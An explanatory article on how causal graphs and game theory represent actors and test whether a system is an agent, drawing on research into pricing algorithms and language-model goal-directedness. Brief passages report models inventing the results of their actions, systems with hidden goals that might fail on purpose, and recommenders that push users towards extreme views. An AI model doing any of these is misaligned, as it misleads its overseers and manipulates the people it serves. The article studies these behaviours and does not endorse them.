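# Telling human actors from AI systems in causal and game-theoretic analysis

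## How causal models and game theory represent an actor

Causal modelling is a mathematical way to describe what would change if someone altered one part of a system. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, security analysts and AI researchers use both, and some now combine them.

Causal models and game theory both describe an actor (whoever or whatever acts) by what it can do, what it knows and what it wants. Neither description includes whether the actor is a person or a computer program, so an analyst can write down a complete model of a market without knowing which traders are human. Whether this is a problem depends on what the model is for.

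### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a drawing of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. An outside change to one variable affects the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. For example, tripping the alarm by hand can prompt the call but has no effect on whether there is a burglar.

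Every variable has a mechanism, the rule that fixes how it depends on its direct causes. Usually the rule is a table of probabilities, with entries such as the chance of an alarm given a burglar and no earthquake. Multiplying the matching entries, one for each variable, gives the probability of any complete state of affairs.

An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which force a variable to one value, written do(X = x), from soft interventions, which replace the variable's mechanism with another. A hard intervention cuts every arrow into the variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

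Observing that a variable has a certain value and forcing it to take that value can lead to different expected outcomes. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, imagine a state that tries to deter an attack with either an explicit or a vague threat. The state is equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose it threatens explicitly only when strong, and the adversary attacks only when the state is weak. The state scores 1 if it escapes attack and −1 if it is attacked while weak. The score is then 1 in every recorded case of an explicit threat. But if allies force the state to threaten explicitly whatever its strength, its expected score is 0, because half the time it is weak and is attacked anyway.

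### Decisions and their surroundings

An influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of nodes. Chance nodes are ordinary variables whose mechanisms the analyst knows. Decision nodes have no mechanism until a decision-maker supplies one, and the arrows into them show what information the decision-maker has when choosing. Utility nodes hold the quantities the decision-maker tries to maximize. The decision-maker's policy is the rule it uses at the decision nodes to choose actions based on what it observes. The best policy has the highest expected total utility.

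In the main example that Everitt and colleagues use, a machine learning system recommends how many calories someone should eat. The recommendation is the decision node and the user's fitness is the utility node. The right recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. The program is the decision-maker, while the user appears as a chance node labelled "physical activity", part of the environment along with the tracker. This is appropriate because, for recommending calories, the user's activity can be treated as a random variable.

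An actor can also move between categories. Vonk and colleagues model their adversary first as a chance node, whose attacks follow fixed probabilities, and then as a decision node with payoffs. The adversary is the same, but in the second model the analyst has to ask how it would respond if the threats changed. Everitt and colleagues connect this choice to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between a physical stance, which treats a thing as a mechanism, and an intentional stance, which treats it as having aims. A causal graph can express the physical stance, and an influence diagram can express the intentional one. An analyst can take either stance towards a person or a program.

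### Games

A situation is a game when one decision-maker's best action depends on what another will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges: a safe one, one under falling rocks, and one full of cobras. If he is alone, he estimates the dangers and picks. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, he also has to reason about her reasoning about him, and the safe bridge may be the worst choice because she will expect him there. The pursuer is a player because her choice responds to what she expects of his. It doesn't matter to the analysis that she is human or that the cobras are alive.

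A player is a decision-maker with a set of available actions, some information, and payoffs that depend on every player's actions. Game theorists often use "strategy" for what is called a "policy" in influence diagrams. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a pricing experiment in which two firms sell the same good to 60 computerised buyers. Each buyer takes one unit from the cheaper firm, at any price up to 4. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, production is free, and a tie splits the buyers evenly. If both firms charge 4, each earns 4 × 30 = 120. A firm that drops to 3 while its rival stays at 4 takes every buyer and earns 180, so a pair of 4s is not an equilibrium of a single round. Neither is a pair of 3s, because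 each firm earns 90 but could earn 120 by undercutting to 2. At 2 each, both earn 60, and undercutting to 1 also earns 60, so neither firm gains by changing its price. The single-round equilibria in which both firms charge the same price are 2, 1 and 0.

This changes when the game is repeated. Suppose a firm that undercuts once earns 180 in that round and nothing afterwards, while a firm that holds its price at 4 earns 120 every round. Holding then yields at least as much expected profit if the chance of another round is at least one third. In the experiment, that chance was 95%.

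This arithmetic would be the same if one firm were a person and the other a computer program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many game theorists want the theory to cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person, so they follow the economist Paul Samuelson in defining utility as whatever an entity's behaviour consistently makes more probable. Other theorists take game theory to explain how people actually reason. Whether a player is human matters a good deal to them because of what they want to explain, but they use the same definitions of player and payoff.

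Some games in the technical literature already include software as a player. In one game that Hammond and colleagues analyse, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system, whose only input is the worker's education, decides whether to offer a job. The program makes the moves and the firm receives the payoffs (3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one), but the two are represented as a single player.

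An analyst can also intervene on a game either before or after the players choose their policies. Players can adapt to a change made before they choose, such as a new fee that a market announces in advance. If the change comes afterwards, as when the market's billing system overcharges without anyone noticing, they continue with policies that may no longer suit them.

### A seller account

In an invented example, a seller account on an online market has one rival selling the same kettle. This situation is fairly ordinary. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) described pricing software as within reach of small sellers.

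When the owner sets the price, today's price is a decision node. Arrows run into it from yesterday's sales and the rival's last price, which the owner knows when deciding. Today's price, the rival's price and the state of demand all have arrows into today's sales. Price and sales both have arrows into profit, which is the owner's utility node.

*A program sets the price.* If the program learns from results, the analyst can keep the whole diagram and put the program at the decision node. The owner then has an earlier decision, which is what program to run. If the program follows a fixed rule, price is more naturally a chance node with a known mechanism, and the only decision left is the owner's choice of rule. Participants in the experiment *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) built programs of this kind from simple instructions, such as holding a fixed price or setting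 a price from the other player's last one.

*The owner follows a program's advice.* The model now has a recommendation node between the information and the price. Arrows run into the owner's decision from this node, from the original information, and perhaps from something the program never receives, such as a phone call from the supplier. She may change the suggested price or accept it unchanged for months.

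In all three cases, shoppers and the rival see only dated prices, not this structure. The experiment by Normann and colleagues had three corresponding treatments, with 100 participants in each. Participants in one treatment set prices themselves, those in another could hand over pricing entirely, and those in the third could take recommendations that they were free to override.

### Four questions about one account

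"Is that a person or a bot?" sounds like one question, but on the seller account it splits into four.

1. Is the thing that sets the price an agent?
2. How many agents are there?
3. Who made this particular decision?
4. Is the actor human?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world, and "agent" has that meaning here.

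Suppose the program only copies the rival's last price. It would keep doing so even if shoppers stopped caring about price, so it is neither human nor an agent in this sense. The owner who chose the program, and who would presumably replace it in that case, is both. Now suppose she hires a clerk to type in whatever figure appears on a screen. The clerk is human but acts only as an instrument in setting the price. Kenton and colleagues write more generally that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

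How many agents to count is a separate question. If the owner and her rival rent the same program, there are two accounts and two owners but possibly only one pricing policy. Normann and colleagues gave every participant the same algorithm, partly because competing firms often buy from a common supplier. Who decides the price can also change from day to day while the number of agents stays the same. If the owner accepts the recommended price on Tuesday and overrides it on Wednesday, Wednesday's price is her decision, but it is harder to say who decided Tuesday's, especially if she would have picked the same figure without any advice.

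### Why an analyst might want the human label

The most obvious reason to distinguish human actors from AI systems is to predict what they will do. The algorithm in the experiment by Normann and colleagues charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. People rarely play this way in similar games. A rival who knows that this algorithm sets the prices can work out that it will charge 1 after being undercut, and will return to 4 after a round in which both firms charge 1. The rival could be far less confident about how a human owner would respond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists whether the theory can predict human behaviour well at all among the field's broad philosophical issues.

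Analysts also need to write down the right game. Participants who delegated fully were bound to the algorithm's prices until that run of rounds ended, so they could not undercut halfway through. Participants who received recommendations could undercut at any time. The two groups therefore played different games, even though the market and payoffs were the same. Strictly, though, the analyst needs to know who controls the price, which is the third question, and the human label is only a rough stand-in for that.

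Some studies are specifically about people. Suppose the market's operator cuts fees to help small traders and wants to know whether they now work shorter hours. A program gains no free time, so an average over all accounts mixes the traders with software that the question doesn't apply to. The problem is worse if nobody recorded which accounts were which.

Amazon's terms for its business buyer accounts make the holder responsible for all activity under the account, so responsibility for a purchase does not depend on who clicked. For sellers, however, Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* require AI agents to identify themselves clearly as automated systems and to cease access on request. Sellers asked in response whether the rule on "automated software" would cover the programs that fetch their orders, and whether a reimbursement service would count as an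 agent. Those are fair questions, and they suggest that a rule can require automated systems to identify themselves before anyone is sure which programs it covers.

### The case that the label is redundant

Someone who takes the definitions at face value can reply that all this is a detour. Let the human label influence the account's policy, the policy influence its prices, and the prices influence sales. In a causal graph, once the middle of a chain is known, the beginning gives no further information about the end. So if the analyst knows the policy,

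P(sales | policy, human) = P(sales | policy).

On this view, the label "human" or "AI" is a crude substitute for a good model of the actor's behaviour, and an analyst who has such a model does not need the label.

The pricing experiment gives this view some support. When the algorithm plays against itself, it holds the price at 4. In the first run of rounds, prices were higher under full delegation, but by the last run, Normann and colleagues found significantly higher prices in the market with no algorithm. Participants had overridden the recommendations and undercut the algorithm's prices, and over time fewer of them adopted it. A model of that behaviour would have predicted the result, whereas anyone reasoning from the label "algorithm" alone would have expected higher prices wherever participants could use it.

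But it would have been a model of what people do when somebody offers them such a program, which the researchers learned by watching people. The equation also assumes that the analyst knows the policy, including what it would do in conditions that have not yet come up. Anyone outside the account sees only past prices, and a copying rule and an attentive owner could produce the same prices for a long time before a change in the market made them differ. Knowing which of the two sets the prices could then be very useful.

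The equation also leaves out any path from the label to sales that doesn't go through the account's own policy. For example, the rival may price differently if he believes he is competing against a machine, whatever the account actually does. How much such beliefs matter, and how far past behaviour can stand in for the label, are empirical questions.

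## Testing whether a system is an agent at all

A program that copies the rival's price and an owner who follows the market can look the same until conditions change. Kenton and colleagues base a formal test on how systems respond to such changes. They start from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, meaning that an agent acts because it expects the action to bring about something it wants. If that is right, changing what the action brings about should change the action, so they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition is practical because an experimenter can alter the effects and see what happens.

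### A mouse on ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips into the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's payoff is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

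A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The chance of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For a mouse that chooses to go left, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the best policy is to choose to go right.

The experimenter can now reverse the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
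|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Reversing either one makes left the better choice. Reversing both leaves right as the better choice, because a mouse that chooses right will now probably slip left, where the cheese probably is.

If the mouse moves as intended with probability p and the cheese is on the right with probability q, choosing right gives it a better chance of getting the cheese than choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The best policy changes only when this number changes sign. With q = 0.9, if the ice gets worse and p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, choosing right still gets the cheese with probability 0.58, compared with 0.42 for choosing left. An experimenter who tried only that change might conclude that the mouse ignores the ice. So a failure to adapt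 is evidence against agency only if the change was big enough to make a different policy better.

The mouse also has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice repeatedly under the new conditions, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese during a single round, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse will go right as usual whether or not it is an agent.

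### Recovering decisions and goals from experiments

An ordinary causal graph of this example has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to its payoff, but it can't show that the mouse's policy depends on the ice. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a second node for its mechanism, adapting the "mechanised" games that Hammond and colleagues developed. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its policy, the one behind its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one behind its payoff is the rule for where the cheese goes. The policy responds to the other two mechanisms, so an arrow runs to it from each of them.

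Causal modellers commonly assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms, because changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Policies are an exception, because an agent adapts its policy to the mechanisms around it.

The arrows do not yet show which things the mouse wants and which only help it get them, so the experimenter cuts links to find out. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping, and its policy stops responding to the ice. This shows that position mattered to the mouse only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter restores that link and instead stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, the policy stops responding to where the cheese is, because the mouse's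 choice can't help it get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's "terminal" if it passes two checks. The second mechanism must still respond to the first when the first variable no longer affects anything downstream, and it must stop responding when the second variable no longer affects anything. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy passes both. It passes the first because nothing lies downstream of the payoff, so cutting the payoff's effects changes nothing. The arrow from the ice mechanism fails the first check because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

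An algorithm can then recover the diagram from experiments. For every pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and draws an arrow if the other responds. It also runs the two checks to find the terminal arrows. A second algorithm uses the diagram to classify the variables. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism, and a chance node otherwise. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

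For the mouse, the procedure gives one decision (its choice), one chance node (its position) and one utility (the cheese). For a chain of causes in which no mechanism responds to any other, it gives a causal graph with no agents. Kenton and colleagues also apply the procedure to a learning program that turns out to contain two agents, and to a machine whose actions a human can override.

They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

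- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its own utility, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents choose the best available policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only decisions adapt because of what lies downstream of them.
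- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

These assumptions are demanding. Almost no one always picks the best policy, and nobody could change a real market as freely as the last assumption requires. Even when some of the assumptions fail, the procedure will find a decision as long as the model includes the goal or a step toward it, the goal matters enough to shape the policy, and the experimenter can make a change that calls for a different policy and that the system can respond to. But it may then also label some things as decisions when they aren't.

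The procedure can also miss agents. In one of the paper's examples, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's payoff but not its own, which depends on what the second agent does. The first agent could still benefit from adopting a policy that the second will respond to, as a shopkeeper benefits from a reputation for matching prices. The procedure doesn't account for this benefit, so it labels the first agent's decision as a chance node.

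### A rock, a thermostat, a frozen policy and a person

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could. It isn't an agent, though, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so by the definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

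Kenton and colleagues treat policies from reinforcement learning in the same way. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. After training, developers often freeze the program's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If someone then swaps the effects of two of its actions, the program will generally carry on as before. If the swap had come before training, the result would have been a different policy. So the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy on its own generally isn't. The thermostat and the frozen policy both follow a rule that was adapted to the world before they were finished, and neither can revise that rule if the world changes.

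Including a system's creator in the test can seem to make anything an agent. A plumber looking for a rock to block a pipe would choose a bigger one for a wider pipe, so by the same reasoning the plumber and the rock together are an agent, even though the rock contributes nothing to the choice. Kenton and colleagues accept that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This causes no problem if the analyst says which system is being tested. The analyst can test the thermostat alone to predict what it will do after the rewiring, but needs to include the designers to explain why it has the rule it has.

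People pass the test most easily. They usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and Kenton and colleagues point out that an experimenter can simply tell them. The mouse needs repeated trials to learn this, and the frozen policy needs retraining.

### Telling a language model that its actions have new effects

A sentence may now be enough to make some machines adapt too. In an invented example, a language model with frozen weights steers a cart by typing LEFT or RIGHT. An experimenter adds a line to its instructions: "LEFT now moves the cart right, and RIGHT moves it left." If the model swaps its commands and still reaches its destination, it has adapted as the mouse did when the ice reversed, and nobody has retrained it.

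Suppose a model that controls a cart reads a line saying that the effects of its commands have been swapped. Whether its policy has changed depends on what the policy includes. If the policy is the complete rule that maps everything the model reads to its next output, it hasn't changed, because the line is one more input and the model would have responded to it in the same way before the swap. But the rule that maps the cart's position to a command has changed, and it changed because the commands have new effects. Anyone drawing the causal graph has to decide whether the line is an ordinary node with an arrow into the decision or part of how the experimenter informs the system of a new mechanism.

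If a standing disposition to react to news disqualifies the model, as the broader reading implies, it would seem to disqualify human drivers too. A driver who hears that somebody has swapped two pedals also responds with a brain that was already disposed to respond that way. The narrower reading fits the test better, and on that reading a language model with frozen weights can be an agent, though an ordinary frozen policy generally can't.

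The experimenter has to state the new effect ("LEFT now moves the cart right") and leave the model to work out what to do. If the experimenter instead gives an order ("Type LEFT instead of RIGHT"), a system that simply obeys would pass without responding to effects at all. A useful control would be to tell the model that its commands no longer move the cart. If it still adjusts them to the destination's position, something other than their effects is driving them.

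How far do current models adapt? The most direct-sounding evidence measures something slightly different. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

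In a hypothetical example, a model builds towers that average 17.1 cm. Random choices would give 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. The score is the model's gain over random choices divided by the gain it could have made, which is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model can do by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. In a separate task, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it could have built.

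All eight models took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. An encouraging instruction ("really go for it") improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models, some of which were at least a year old, and left out "thinking" models because they often invented the results of their actions.

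These scores do not settle whether a system is an agent, because a frozen policy that happened to be perfect for its task would score 1 and still fail the mouse's test. The study does show that a model can understand what would help and not do it, so when a model fails to adapt, an experimenter can't assume that it failed to understand the new effects.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing adaptation. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. Others had a key but no door, so picking up the key achieved nothing. The instructions explained what keys and doors do.

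The model picked up the key in 100% of runs with a door and in 17% of runs without one, so its behaviour depended heavily on whether the key was useful, with no change to its weights. But 75% of its wrong moves in the grids without a door were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Part of its response to keys seems to persist when they are no longer useful, which is what the control with the disconnected cart is meant to detect.

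Arghal and colleagues also rotated and reflected the grids and found no significant change in performance. This shows the model can cope with unfamiliar layouts, but the commands still had their usual effects, so "up" moved it up. A test closer to the mouse case would keep the map and swap what the commands do, which neither study did. The evidence also comes from one model, which the researchers chose partly for its manageable size.

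They warn against relying on behaviour alone. A system may fail because the task is too hard for it, and a system with hidden goals might behave well, or fail on purpose, to serve them. They therefore examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, which makes it less likely that the model reached the goal by accident but doesn't show how it would respond if its actions had new effects.

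Perrier and Bennett (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, where they argue that language model agents are not agents in the normal sense. The underlying models keep no record from one exchange to the next, can answer the same question differently each time, and may behave very differently after a small change in wording. If so, an experimenter who announces a new effect and sees new behaviour can't be sure whether the effect or the phrasing caused it.

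Repeating the runs and wording the same announcement in several ways would deal with much of this. A policy can also be partly random, as long as its probabilities change when the effects of its actions do. The model's lack of memory is a more serious problem. A driver who is told that the pedals have been swapped will still know tomorrow, but the model will go back to its old commands once its instructions no longer mention the swap. This suggests testing an instance (one running copy of the model with its own context) and treating the result as valid only while that context lasts.

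### When a person is the thing to influence

The same diagrams can represent a system that acts on people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content to a user. Such a program could earn more clicks by pushing users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. As a safeguard, Everitt and others had earlier proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than the clicks the user actually makes.

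In the graph of this design, an arrow runs from the recommendation to the user's later opinion, but none runs from that opinion to the program's reward. The user's opinions are chance nodes, part of the program's surroundings as the ice is part of the mouse's. The program seems to have no incentive to change them, as Everitt and others concluded.

Kenton and colleagues show that whether a recommendation program's policy adapts to its influence on people depends on where its predictions come from. In an invented example, developers fit the program's user model to last month's records, in which people who saw angry videos became angrier and clicked more. The model then predicts more clicks after angry videos, so the program recommends more of them. If people had responded with boredom, the records would have been different, and so would the program's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how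 recommendations influence people, even though the drawn graph has no arrow from their later opinions to the reward.

The ordinary graph leaves out a link between mechanisms. How people react affects how the reward is calculated, which in turn affects the policy. If the developers had obtained the predictions by a procedure that doesn't depend on how people react to recommendations, this link would not exist and the program would not be steering anyone's opinions in a goal-directed way, but its ordinary graph would be the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such graphs are a reliable guide to incentives only when no variable other than a decision has a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms.

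The user is still an agent in ordinary life. She is a chance node here because the model includes only the ways the program can affect her. If the analyst added her choice of whether to open the app, along with what she wants from it, she would appear in the diagram as a second decision-maker.

### Definitions that start from description

Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a thing as if it had beliefs and aims, suggests another way to decide what is an agent. Something is an agent if this is a useful way to understand and predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn that into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by a goal it tries to reach in its surroundings. They then ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. Starting from even odds,

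P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same for the device descriptions. Simple rules can carry more weight in the average than complicated ones.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which picks its next move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the results favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured the device description by more than 200 million to 1. The results still favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

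This approach gives different answers from the causal test. Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. They also consider the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that picks moves with a trained network and without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short, so the network looks like an agent. Yet if the rules for winning were reversed, the frozen network would presumably keep playing to win under the old ones.

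Kenton and colleagues see this as the flaw, because a method that considers only what a system actually does can mistake accidental success for agency, as with the rock in the pipe. They add that very simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, provide too little behaviour for a goal to summarise. A defender of the calculation could answer that "it stays where it is" describes the rock at least as simply as any goal does, and that odds close to even are the right result after seeing a single choice. The calculation also works on recordings of past behaviour, which may be all that an outsider has. But it can't show whether behaviour that looks purposeful will adapt to new conditions, because finding that out requires changing the conditions.

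The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The triangle is clearly an agent if the agent descriptions allow a change of goal, but the device description fits better if each agent must keep a single goal throughout.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts to its inputs to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive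 if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. The disagreement about the language model and its cart is another example of this dependence on a prior choice.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their own test depends on which variables the analyst includes. They imagine three analysts studying a thermometer. The first includes its blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, and finds that the blueprint is a decision made to get correct readings. The second leaves out the blueprint, and the thermometer itself becomes the decision. The third leaves out whether the readings are correct, and the thermometer becomes the goal. All three models are reasonable descriptions of the same events.

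Even if agency depends on the analyst's frame of reference, analysts can still test for it. Once an analyst has fixed the boundary, the variables and the way of informing the system, an experiment can show whether the system's policy changes. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people measure it without difficulty. If analysts could make anything an agent or not by choosing whatever frame they pleased, that would be a serious problem. Abel and colleagues do call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, and they say they have not formally proved their claim. Two analysts who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may simply have drawn the boundary in different places, which they can check.

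### Agents and non-agents, humans and machines

These tests can separate agents from non-agents if the frame is stated and the experimenter has enough control over the surroundings. They clearly separate the rock from the mouse. The answer is less settled for language models, because in the experiments so far the models adapted only partly to what objects are for, and none of the experiments reversed the effects of the models' own actions.

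Tests for agency do not separate humans from machines, because they don't measure what a system is made of. A pricing program that retrains every night can pass, while a clerk who only types in prices from a screen fails. A person who acts from habit, or who doesn't know that anything has changed, may also fail.

Kenton and colleagues probe their assumptions with a case in which a human and a robot share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The experiments correctly identify which policies respond to which mechanisms. But because the human and the robot have the same utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent and doesn't show which ones the human made.

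## Copies, shared code and the number of players

Game theorists usually begin with a fixed list of players. The list is easy to write when the players are people, because each has one body and one memory. Other players also can't look inside a person to see what he or she has decided. Software makes the list harder to write. If the owner of the seller account and her rival rent the same pricing program, the market might have two players or one, and either seller may be able to find out exactly what the other's program will do.

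### What changes when a player is software

Anyone who has a program's files can copy it. The idea behind a Nash equilibrium is that one player could change its policy while the others keep theirs, which can fail when players run copies of the same program. If two accounts use the same pricing program, for example, an update from the supplier changes both policies together.

Other players may also be able to read a program. In an ordinary game, players know each other's options and often each other's payoffs, but they have to work out each other's plans. A seller who obtains her rival's ten-line pricing rule can read the plan. The files of a large neural network would help her much less. She could examine its billions of weights, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that nobody has much idea what they mean.

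She could still run the network on the prices it will receive as input tomorrow and, if its output isn't random, learn what it will charge. Simulation therefore violates the assumption that players who move at the same time choose without knowing each other's moves.

Resetting a program to a saved state erases its memory of everything that happened after that state was saved. In the repeated pricing game, holding the price at 4 is profitable only because a rival can remember being undercut and retaliate, which a program restarted every round can't do. Resets also let the other side negotiate with the same program fifty times and keep only the best result, while the program can't distinguish the fiftieth attempt from the first.

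A player can also bind itself to a program. Most game theory assumes that players can reconsider when the time comes to act, so a promise is credible only if keeping it will be worthwhile at that point. An owner who can't change her program until next week can credibly make promises that she would otherwise break.

### Playing against a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much copying can matter. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

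Now suppose that the other player's move matches the first player's with probability p, whichever move the first player makes. The expected payoffs, given each move, are

cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

defect: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

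Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the player should act on this. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it recommends cooperating when p is above 5/7. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The first player's move doesn't cause the second player's, so the causal theorist treats the chance that the other player cooperates as a fixed number q. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, however similar the players are.

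*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the disagreement with the same kind of graph that Kenton and others use to look for agents, in which every variable has a second node for its mechanism. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player faces a twin with identical source code. Arrows run from the source code to the player's and the twin's decision rules, from each rule to the corresponding move, and from both moves to the payoff.

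The evidential theorist calculates E[U | D = d], the expected payoff given that the player's move is d. The move is evidence about the rule that produced it, and therefore about the source code, the twin's rule and the twin's move. The causal theorist calculates E[U | do(D = d)], the expected payoff when something outside the graph sets the move to d. That intervention cuts the arrow from the player's rule to the player's move, so the move carries no information about the source code and doesn't change the probability of the twin's move.

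Both quantities are measurable. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers watch 1,000 pairs of copies play and find that 90% of the pairs make matching moves. They then replace one copy's move in each pair with a coin toss, and the share of matches falls to about half. The 90% figure matters to an evidential theorist, while the fall to about half confirms the causal theorist's claim that one copy's move has no effect on the other's.

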